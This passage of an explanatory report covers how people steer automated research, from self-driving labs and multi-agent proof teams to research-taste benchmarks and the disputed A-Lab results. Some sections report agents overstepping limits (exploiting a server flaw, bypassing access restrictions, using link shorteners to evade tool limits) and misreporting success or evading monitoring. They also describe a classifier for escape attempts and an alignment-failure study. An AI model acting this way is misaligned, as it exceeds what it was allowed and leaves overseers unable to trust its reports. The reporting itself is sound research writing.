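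*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later review from the same group, found that an algorithm's advantage over a reference strategy consistently peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per parameter. The BEAR's shapes had eleven parameters, so the peak would come at 110 to 220 experiments, or less than a week's work. Nearly all of the campaign came after that, which may be one reason people's changes mattered so much.

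### Six settings and four plots

Snapp and Brown compare the operator to a driver with controls to adjust and gauges to read. The controls are six settings, and the BEAR team changed or tuned all of them.

| Setting | What people decide | Example from the BEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Range of parameters | Which experiments the software may consider | Allowing shapes with a wavy twist |
| Metric | Which number counts as performance | Best efficiency at any stress limit, in place of one fixed limit |
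| Surrogate model | How the software predicts untried results | Describing a part by its mass per unit of height instead of its perimeter |
| Acquisition function | How the software weighs a good prediction against an uncertain one | Switching between three types of function |
| Search for candidates | How many untried options the software scores, and where | Replacing a fixed grid with random points spread evenly across the range |
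| Training data | Which past results the surrogate model learns from | Using only results near the best part |

The operator monitors the research by regularly checking four kinds of plot. The laboratory keeps running while the operator decides what to do, so a slow decision doesn't delay the experiments.

| Plot | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Response scatter plot: results against one parameter at a time | The best results are at the edge of the allowed range | Widen the range |
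| Parity plot: predicted against measured results | Predictions bear little relation to results | Explore more |
| | Nearly every prediction falls within the expected measurement error | Revise the surrogate model, which is overfitting |
| | Predictions level off while the best results keep rising | Train on results near the best |
| Proximity plot: earlier results against their distance from the chosen experiment | The software is choosing experiments closer to old ones, or further away, than the operator intended | Change the acquisition function |
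| | Results vary widely among experiments the model treats as similar | Revise the surrogate model |
| Performance gamut: results on two measures at once | Very different kinds of result get the same score | Change the metric |
| | The options under consideration leave large gaps | Score more candidates |

The parity plot led to the change at experiment 17,730. When the model was trained on all 13,250 valid results, its predictions levelled off at an efficiency of about 0.7. A model trained on 4,060 results near the top predicted the best parts much better. Cutting the data to 410 results made the predictions worse, so an operator can also remove too much data.

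Researchers cannot always respond to a warning by changing a setting. In one of Snapp and Brown's scatter plots, the best results were at the edge of the range for a material property, but no available material had a value beyond that edge. The team could still use the plot to see what kind of new material would be worth developing.

The heated printer bed fits the framework less neatly, because it isn't one of the six settings and the rejected parts were missing from the data behind the plots. The researchers found the problem in their quality-control records, where the same parts were passing one check and failing another. They also reviewed print defects every day. An operator therefore needs to watch what the system rejects as well as what it keeps. Snapp and Brown recommend using all the available evidence to judge whether an experiment went properly, but warn against letting software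 reject unusual results automatically, because in a search for something rare and excellent, the best result may look like an error.

The framework is advice from people with unusually long experience of one system. They did not test whether operators who use the plots get better results than those who don't.

### Familiar options and uncertain ones

One common acquisition function shows why an operator needs the plots as well as the settings. It is close to the formula given earlier for a self-driving laboratory, but Snapp and Brown use the variance, which is the square of the uncertainty:

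score = predicted mean + λ × variance.

The operator chooses λ (lambda), which serves the same purpose as *k* in the earlier formula. Suppose option A is a small change to a successful design, with a predicted efficiency of 0.70 and a variance of 0.0025, and option B is an unfamiliar design with a predicted efficiency of 0.55 and a variance of 0.09.

| λ | Score for A | Score for B | Next experiment |
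|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.550 | A |
| 1 | 0.7025 | 0.640 | A |
| 5 | 0.7125 | 1.000 | B |
| 25 | 0.7625 | 2.800 | B |

The choice switches from A to B when λ is about 1.7. Snapp and Brown show the same four values of λ on their own data and describe 1 as a balance between exploring and refining. But with the numbers above, a λ of 1 still selects A, the familiar option.

The effect of λ also depends on the units. If the laboratory recorded efficiency as a percentage, the means would be 100 times larger and the variances 10,000 times larger. With λ still at 1, A would score 95 and B 955, so the software would try B. An operator can't tell from λ alone how much the software will explore, but can see it in the proximity plot, which shows how far each new experiment is from the old ones.

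### Handing over from an engineer to an algorithm

People who can change a run at any time also have to know when to leave it alone. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues studied this at Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023). They created a game based on one step in chipmaking, in which a plasma etches a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players submitted recipes of settings such as pressure, power and temperature, and a simulator returned measurements and a picture of the hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch, and players aimed to reach the target at the lowest cost. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

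Six engineers with doctorates played the game. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three junior ones for the same progress, and the best of them finished for $105,000. Three algorithms, each pairing a surrogate model with an acquisition function, then played 100 games apiece, starting from random recipes. They beat the best engineer in 13 of the 300 games. Kanarik and colleagues stopped most of the losing games at $105,000 but let one continue, and it cost $739,000.

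They then had the best engineer hand over to the algorithms at one of five points in the game. The algorithms received the engineer's results up to that point and a narrower range for the settings, which the engineer had chosen. The engineer had no further say. After the earliest handover, the algorithms usually ended up costing more than the engineer alone. The cost fell as the handover moved later, until the third point, and then rose again. At the third point, the best algorithm had a median total cost of $52,000, including what the engineer had spent.

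The engineers made fast progress at first because they knew how plasmas tend to behave and could ignore most possible recipes. They slowed down near the target, where they had to get several measurements right at once. In 95% of their recipes, they changed only one or two settings, while the algorithms changed many together. After the third point, the engineer's recipes still cost as much as before but no longer helped the algorithm much.

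The narrower range may account for much of the benefit. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that choosing recipes at random within it would beat the engineer's cost 13% of the time, compared with 11% for the best algorithm without any help. This result suggests that an expert's time may be well spent on choosing a sensible range, which is the first of Snapp and Brown's six settings.

Near the end of a search, people may do more good by correcting the system's model than by picking experiments themselves. In the etching game, the engineer was choosing individual recipes and did best to withdraw well before the target. The BEAR team stepped in late to change how the software chose experiments, and then broke the record. Kanarik and colleagues didn't test that kind of late help, so the two studies may not conflict.

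Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers to find it hard not to intervene, because the algorithms made choices that looked wasteful and gave no reasons for them. An engineer who intervened might raise the cost. The study did not test this prediction, since nobody in the game could interrupt an algorithm. It also used a simulator, and its main comparison relied on one engineer's results. Kanarik and colleagues found the best moment for a handover only by trying all five, and they do not yet know how to identify it in advance.

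### Directing a team of agents

With a single AI agent, the settings are mostly instructions. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a developer guide in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, covers how much effort the agent should make, when it needs approval, how it reports progress and how it uses subagents (other agents that do part of its work). Like Snapp and Brown's framework, the guide links symptoms to adjustments. For example, a user whose agent stops too early can turn to a section on finishing the whole task. But the user has to watch the agent to notice the symptom, which is much harder with a large team of agents.

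*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes two such teams at Anthropic. In the first, one researcher directed dozens of agents for 11 days as they wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic solved this by moving them to Prove2Me, a platform that linked each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could look up which statements were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents could work at the same time without editing one another's files.

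In the second, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. The only steering-like messages during the run were 19 automatic reminders to the lead agent of the time remaining, with encouragement to keep going.

The second team had several advantages that probably reduced its need to steer the agents during the run. It used a newer model, started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first project, and had an automatic grader check each proof. People had supplied much of the direction before the run began, which is possible when they can list the milestones and a computer can check each one. A team studying whether models deceive their users may be unable to list milestones in advance or check them automatically.

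The hierarchy probably helped too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and nobody in charge. The team's supervisor should therefore consider whether to appoint a lead.

Speed makes automated research hard to supervise. The 1,000 agents produced around 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 70 million an hour. If a fast reader gets through 20,000 tokens an hour, it would take 3,500 people to keep up. The BEAR, by contrast, tested about 50 parts a day, few enough for a researcher to look over all of them.

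Agents can also act in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. A research agent with internet access could behave the same way while its supervisors saw only its results.

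### Gauges for research agents

A measure used to monitor a team of agents has to change while there is still time to act, and it should point to something a person can adjust. It also has to come from records the agents can't edit.

Agents' progress reports are a poor gauge of how a run is going. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions, and seriously evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. If research agents misrepresented their success at the same rate, 1,000 sessions would produce about 20 seriously misleading reports. Throughout a run, a supervisor could check a random sample of reports against the logs and use the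 error rate to decide how far to rely on the rest.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, already in use, that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is valuable, but a run can obey every rule and still make no progress.

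Gauges based on the laboratory plots could help with that, though they would first need to be tested on agents. One could be a version of the parity plot that doesn't need a surrogate model. Each agent would predict its score before an experiment, and separate software would store the prediction. If the predictions bore no relation to the results, the agents would probably not understand the problem well enough to refine a method, and the supervisor could tell them to explore. A score far above its prediction could be a discovery or a shortcut, so it would deserve a closer look. But agents could improve their prediction record by choosing experiments with obvious outcomes.

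The equivalent of a proximity plot for automated research would show how much each new proposal resembles earlier ones. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches. A running count of distinct methods would let a supervisor notice this convergence as it happened and give the agents different directions.

For the performance gamut, the team would plot the target score against a second score that the agents aren't trying to raise. In the honesty project, the target score might be the share of failures that a model admits, and the second score might be the share of successes that it wrongly reports as failures. The second score would reveal whether a model got a perfect target score by always reporting failure.

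The heated printer bed is also a reason to track failed runs. When Martin's colleagues put about 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. If this happened in alignment research, methods that needed more memory would fail more often, and agents might abandon good ideas for reasons unrelated to their merit.

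The response scatter plot is harder to adapt. In a laboratory, good results at the edge of the range are a reason to widen it. Agents that keep running into limits on data or internet access may also need looser limits, but they may instead be trying to get around a justified restriction, as Claude did. A supervisor can use a count of blocked attempts to see where to look, but has to read what the agents were doing to decide whether to loosen or tighten the limit.

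Even good metrics are little use if a run ends before anyone looks at them. The BEAR team had two years to notice patterns, while the 1,000 agents finished in little more than a day. For runs that fast, people need to decide beforehand which readings should automatically pause the work, and make sure someone is available when it stops.

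## Judging which research ideas are worth pursuing

A team can choose a sound metric, steer its agents well and still spend months on a question that doesn't matter. Avoiding that takes research judgement, also called research taste. Suppose the team working on honesty has 20 proposals and enough staff and computing power for three. To choose well, it has to guess how much each answer would matter, whether the experiment would work, and whether another group has already done it.

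If an agent can try a proposal in half an hour, a wrong guess wastes little time. A team with 20 proposals can try them all and keep whichever works, so it may need less judgement than before to choose between them. But trying them all only helps if a trial shows whether an idea is any good.

### One skill or several

Tests of research judgement vary in what they measure. *TastyBench* (2025) tests whether models can predict, before anyone tries an approach, whether it will succeed, and measures success by how quickly papers gather citations. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. It doesn't test how well models pick problems, because it gives them all the same one.

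TasteVal has eight tasks typical of AI development. The model under test proposes experiments and a separate coding agent carries them out, so the model's coding ability doesn't affect the result. Sherburn expresses the score as a compute multiplier, meaning that a model that matches a human expert with half the compute scores 2. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of the experts who tried it, and 24 experts took part in all. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above 1, the score for matching the best expert attempt.

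Models do less well when they have to find the problem themselves. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models matched the communities' broad directions but were much worse at matching their concrete approaches. This is a weaker test of quality than Hall and Myers's, because a proposal can be good even if it differs from what researchers later did. The three benchmarks suggest that a model can be strong in one part of research judgement and weak in another.

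There is some evidence that research judgement is also distinct from other research skills in people. MATS, an AI safety fellowship, gave 393 applicants a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports almost no correlation (0.03) between scores on this test and a combined score for research, technical and soft skills. Both scores were similarly weak predictors of which applicants the mentors would rank. If you picked one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one would have the higher test score about 63% of the time.

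Mentors' rankings are a poor measure of research quality, and the mentors may have seen the test scores. The test may also reward something a chatbot can supply. The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top tier's 64.4.

### A discredited study of materials scientists

The best-known laboratory evidence on this skill is unusable. It comes from a paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted in November 2024 about a US company that had given its materials researchers an AI tool. The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study* lists the paper's main claims: 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. The paper attributed much of the benefit to top scientists' judgement, because they could supposedly tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing.

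In its statement *Assuring an accurate research record* (16 May 2025), MIT said that, after a confidential review, it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion. By then, the findings had been widely discussed in the literature on AI and science.

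Good judgement may still matter as much as the paper claimed, but an argument that cites the paper needs other evidence. The etching game at Lam Research provides a little, since the senior engineers did better than the junior ones. But all the engineers were choosing recipes for a target that someone else had set, which is a much narrower task than deciding what to study.

### Agents against 28 researchers

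In alignment, the closest thing to a direct contest between people's ideas and agents' ideas is a study from the four-month Anthropic Fellows Program. When Chen and colleagues first published it in August 2026, they claimed in the title that automated researchers could "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. In a revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) limit the claim to problems that researchers already know how to measure, of which they chose ten.

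| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request disguised by a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, says something it otherwise treats as false |
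| Hallucination | Adds claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then looked for a way to train a small open model to avoid the failure. Each agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote up the one it ranked highest as a short paper without results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers. Another checked that the paper matched the code.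 The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, a separate program scored it, and the agent shared the result with the others. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours, or until scores stopped improving.

The score combined three to five safety benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. For each failure, they also held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures.

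The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer a clean test of the ones they chose. They tested those with Petri, an auditing tool that simulates scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods made the model safer for almost every type of failure and conversation length, and also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

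Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training method and its data. A second expert reviewed each proposal before Chen and colleagues implemented it and trained the model with three random seeds.

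The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the check on general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

### What the contest measured

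The researchers had one attempt and never saw a result, while an agent could read its scores and adjust. This was a severe handicap for the researchers, because a method that worked on three benchmarks and narrowly missed on the fourth scored zero under the geometric mean, and they had no chance to fix it.

The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in each score had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the highest score would be expected to be about 5 points too high. With four human ideas, roughly the average per failure, it would be expected to be about 2 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

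The contest also doesn't show that the agents had better judgement. At a rate of 150 methods in at most 48 hours, a team of agents would have scored about 20 methods by the time it passed the best human idea. The typical human idea could therefore have been better than the typical agent idea, even though the humans lost. A direct comparison of judgement would have to give both sides the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

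Chen and colleagues tested whether people's ideas were useful starting points. They ran 30 new searches that each began from one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully before they could change it, and could abandon it only after a fair trial. The two groups performed about equally well.

Another experiment on jailbreaks helps explain this. Some teams of five agents received no human idea, some shared one, and some received five different ones. The teams with five ideas started with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. In Anthropic's earlier weak-to-strong experiment, however, giving each agent a different broad direction helped.

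Human ideas may also have added little because the agents would have found similar ones anyway. All the agents had a survey of the published literature, much of which the human researchers presumably knew too. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method were both based on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. AI judges also rated the human ideas for sycophancy and power seeking as slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods. So for well-studied failures with tests that need few resources, an experienced researcher's specific idea for a method seems to help a team of agents little. The people who ran the study still decided which failures to work on and how to measure them.

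### How often experts agree

If research judgement is a reliable skill, experienced researchers should tend to prefer the same proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often they agree, as part of building a benchmark for AI models.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety projects, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner, and reported how confident they were. Baig and colleagues then compared each person's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been part of that discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

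| Preferences counted | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Discussion alone did not help, and confidence alone helped only a little. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when researchers had discussed the proposals and still felt sure, which was true of about a fifth of the comparisons. The 83% in the last row comes from just 18 pairs of proposals.

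To see what 53% means, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement of 53% gives a *p* of about 0.62, which means a researcher judging alone would pick the worse proposal nearly four times in ten. If researchers share mistaken assumptions, the true *p* is lower, because shared mistakes also count as agreement.

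There are reasons to be less pessimistic. The same model wrote all the proposals, and an AI filter had already removed the weaker ones. Nearly three quarters of the scores were 2 or 3, and even good judges will disagree about proposals of similar quality. A reader also pointed out in the online comments on *TASTE* that researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion.

Some of the disagreement was easy to fix. Baig and colleagues had a model classify the causes of 129 disagreements from transcripts of the discussions. In 17% someone had misread the proposal, in 9% someone didn't know about earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both people. More careful reading would not settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, such as whether a technique would generalise, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance,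 novelty and feasibility.

These results weaken the claim that an experienced researcher's judgement is reliable in general, but support the narrower claim that researchers can often recognise a large difference in quality when they have discussed it and feel confident. Even then, they could agree and be wrong, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which produced better research. A team choosing between proposals could copy the procedure by scoring them separately, discussing them in pairs and recording confidence. If nobody feels sure after that, choosing the cheaper project would be reasonable.

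### How models scored on TASTE

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and was highly confident about after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. These criteria left 92 pairs. Other researchers' scores matched the preferred choice 77% of the time, which is the paper's estimate of expert accuracy. This estimate applies to these selected pairs and would be too high for an ordinary set of proposals.

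Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 scored 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest at 41%. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so most of the models' scores are not clearly different from each other or from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer, but most other models did not clearly benefit.

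The gap between researchers and models is also less certain than it looks. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred choices, so the benchmark depends heavily on one person's taste. Four proposals appear ten times each, and on the 52 pairs without them, researchers score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. Scores can also change with the wording of the task. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when it had to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when it gave its own.

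Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them, which the instructions said not to do. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question.

Another reader objected that the researchers had discussed their choices and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked together. A researcher judging alone might do no better than the models.

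The newest model that Baig and colleagues tested came out in July 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of that autumn. TasteVal and the test by Hall and Myers are more recent, but neither involves choosing between safety proposals.

The paper also describes a small real-world trial from December 2025. The team generated 40 proposals with a different AI system and entered the best two in the selection round for the Anthropic Fellows Program without revealing that an AI had written them. No one noticed. One proposal came last and the other ranked 37th out of 74.

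### Africa and Leike on the bottleneck

Researchers disagree about how much this will limit automated alignment research. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa argued that the main bottlenecks are formalisation and strategic judgement. Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question. To study whether models are deceptively aligned, for example, someone has to define deceptive alignment well enough to be confident that a test detects it. Strategic judgement means deciding which directions deserve attention.

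Africa expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but to make people only perhaps twice as productive at formalisation, with no larger jump within 18 months. As experiments become easier to run, the choice of experiment would account for more of the difference between good and bad research. Africa therefore recommended that funders stop paying people to implement ideas and instead invest in researchers with good taste.

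The evidence for this was mostly informal. In three of the five research agendas that Africa considered, researchers had not yet found the right precise questions, and Africa described the quantitative evidence on formalisation as "thin". The essay also allows that a machine might be able to reproduce taste by searching through many possibilities.

By contrast, Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that taste-based decisions take up only a very small fraction of the time spent on alignment research. Leike works on alignment at Anthropic and so has a stake in the success of its research agents. If models have poor taste, Leike suggests, people could train them on examples of good taste. They could also let models try many ideas, including ones a person with better taste would skip, then filter the findings and have models replicate the most interesting ones. In Leike's view, researchers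 can already measure progress in several areas of alignment, which would make this filtering possible.

The time a decision takes is a poor guide to its importance, because a team can choose a project in an afternoon and spend six months on it. Leike's stronger argument is that teams can try ideas and filter out the bad ones instead of choosing among them in advance. Whether this works depends on how many resources a trial takes and how well its result separates good ideas from bad ones.

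### When filtering can replace choosing

Chen and colleagues' study is the best evidence for Leike's view. Trials took half an hour, the benchmarks gave a usable score, and, without any human ideas, agents found methods that held up on new tests. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. These results are also consistent with Africa's view, since improving a model on a known benchmark is the kind of work that Africa expected AI to automate.

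In the same study, results depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. When one team of agents worked with a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On one of two related benchmarks the method closed only 2%, and on the other it made the model worse. Teams that each worked with one jailbreak benchmark had the same problem. Chen and colleagues note that it is hard to predict which benchmark will produce a method that generalises, and recommend using as many as possible. Choosing benchmarks well is part of what Africa means by formalisation.

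A filter can also stop being useful for comparing the better ideas. For deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored about as safe on Petri as the winner. For prompt injection, nearly all of the improvement came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they tested only four methods for each failure.

Filtering becomes harder when good ideas are rare. Suppose agents try 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It will pass 18 good ideas and 49 bad ones, so most of the ideas that pass will be bad. If the test's errors are random, repeating it will leave about 16 good ideas and 2 bad ones. But if the 49 passed because of a flaw in the test, they will probably pass again.

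A reader replied to Leike's essay with the concern that closely related models may make the same mistakes, so having them replicate each other's work may not expose an error.

Better judgement about which ideas to test would make the test's results more reliable. If someone could choose ideas so that 100 of the 1,000 were good, the same test would pass 90 good ideas and 45 bad ones. Two thirds of the apparent successes would be real, instead of about a quarter.

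There is also evidence that many attempts and a clear score can't always make up for weak ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result and covers only one technique.

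Outside software, trials are often too expensive for this approach. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports a survey of 637 American and British researchers, nearly half of whom had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Some alignment research has the same problem. Chen and colleagues point out that certain failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that observing them may take many long runs. A team that can do only five such runs has to choose them carefully.

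TASTE shows that models are poor at choosing proposals in advance, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because Leike suggests filtering the results afterwards. TASTE also raises a difficulty for Africa, because the researchers it tested often disagreed about which proposals were good. Africa had senior researchers in mind, and most of the people in TASTE were probably more junior. Senior researchers might agree more, but funders who want to back people with good taste would first need a way to identify them.

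Africa's 18-month forecast runs until September 2027. In Sherburn's results, the best model already outperforms experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem, but that advantage doesn't extend to failures nobody has defined yet. Chen and colleagues say some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. In those cases, agents have no score to improve until someone notices the failure, decides it matters and works out how to test for it.

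## Catching errors in automated results

Suppose agents report that a new training method makes a model more honest. They could be wrong in three ways, and each needs a different check.

An execution error occurs when the machine didn't do what it recorded. For example, the agents might have logged a training run on 10,000 examples when most of the files had failed to load. A misreading occurs when the experiment ran as recorded but a person or program misinterpreted the measurement, perhaps by counting refusals as honest answers. An unsupported claim occurs when the result is right but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. For example, a model that admits more of its coding mistakes isn't necessarily more honest about anything else.

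Reviewers find execution errors by comparing the record with what happened, and misreadings by checking the raw data. Unsupported claims can pass both checks because the numbers may all be correct. To catch these claims, a reviewer has to know what else could explain the numbers and what other researchers have already found.

Chemists found misreadings and unsupported claims in results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, after the results had passed peer review at *Nature*. The case is unusually well documented because the critics went through the compounds one by one and the laboratory's team later published a correction.

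### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that the A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 novel compounds it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. The team chose compounds that the calculations predicted to be stable, or nearly so, and that were missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of crystals that people have made.

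Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software tried new recipes. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their targets.

X-ray diffraction can distinguish compounds because the atoms in a crystal repeat in a regular pattern. X-rays scatter strongly from this pattern only at certain angles, which gives a graph with peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. If a powder contains several compounds, their peaks appear on the same graph and often overlap.

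The A-Lab's software analyzed each graph in two steps. First, a neural network compared it with the patterns of candidate compounds. For each target, the team trained a network on known compounds containing the same elements, plus the target itself. The target's pattern was a simulation based on its calculated structure, because the team gave the A-Lab no measured one. The network made each identification 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the same answer.

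A second program then tested the identification with Rietveld refinement, a standard method. It calculated the graph that the identified compounds should produce and adjusted details, such as the spacing of the atoms and the amount of each compound, until the calculated graph matched the measured one as closely as possible.

### Crystals whose atoms share sites

The dispute over these results is mostly about disorder, which here means that two or more elements share the same set of positions in a crystal. For example, a crystal might contain three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. If the crystal is ordered, nickel always sits in the same place in each block of four sites. If it is disordered, each site has a one-in-four chance of holding nickel and otherwise holds magnesium.

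Both crystals contain the same elements in the same proportions. Order makes the repeating unit larger or less symmetrical, which may add peaks to the X-ray graph or change the heights of existing ones. X-rays scatter from electrons, so if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, the difference can be too small to see.

The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because the standard calculations cannot put a quarter of a nickel atom on a site. A compound that chemists have known for decades in a disordered form can therefore enter the database as an ordered structure that nobody has reported. Software that searches for unreported structures will then return it as new.

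### What the critics found

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the 41 compounds, plus two more that the A-Lab's team had made by regrinding and reheating failed samples. The chemists, from Princeton and University College London, extracted the X-ray data from the published graphs, which they acknowledged was not ideal, and concluded that none of the 43 compounds was new.

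They looked most closely at 36 compounds that made up more than half of the product, and found problems with 35 of them. Some had more than one problem.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
| The calculated graph matched the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure used in the analysis was not the one predicted | 8 |
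| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The 24 compounds in the top row are the two thirds that Leeman and colleagues considered likely to be known disordered materials. One of them was a magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄. If its metals had been ordered, the graph would have had a peak near 21.1°, and it didn't. The spacing of the atoms gave a second clue. Magnesium oxide has a repeating unit 4.214 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and nickel oxide has one of 4.1718. When the two mix at random, the width falls roughly in proportion to the share of nickel. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.20311, so

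share of nickel = (4.214 − 4.20311) ÷ (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26.

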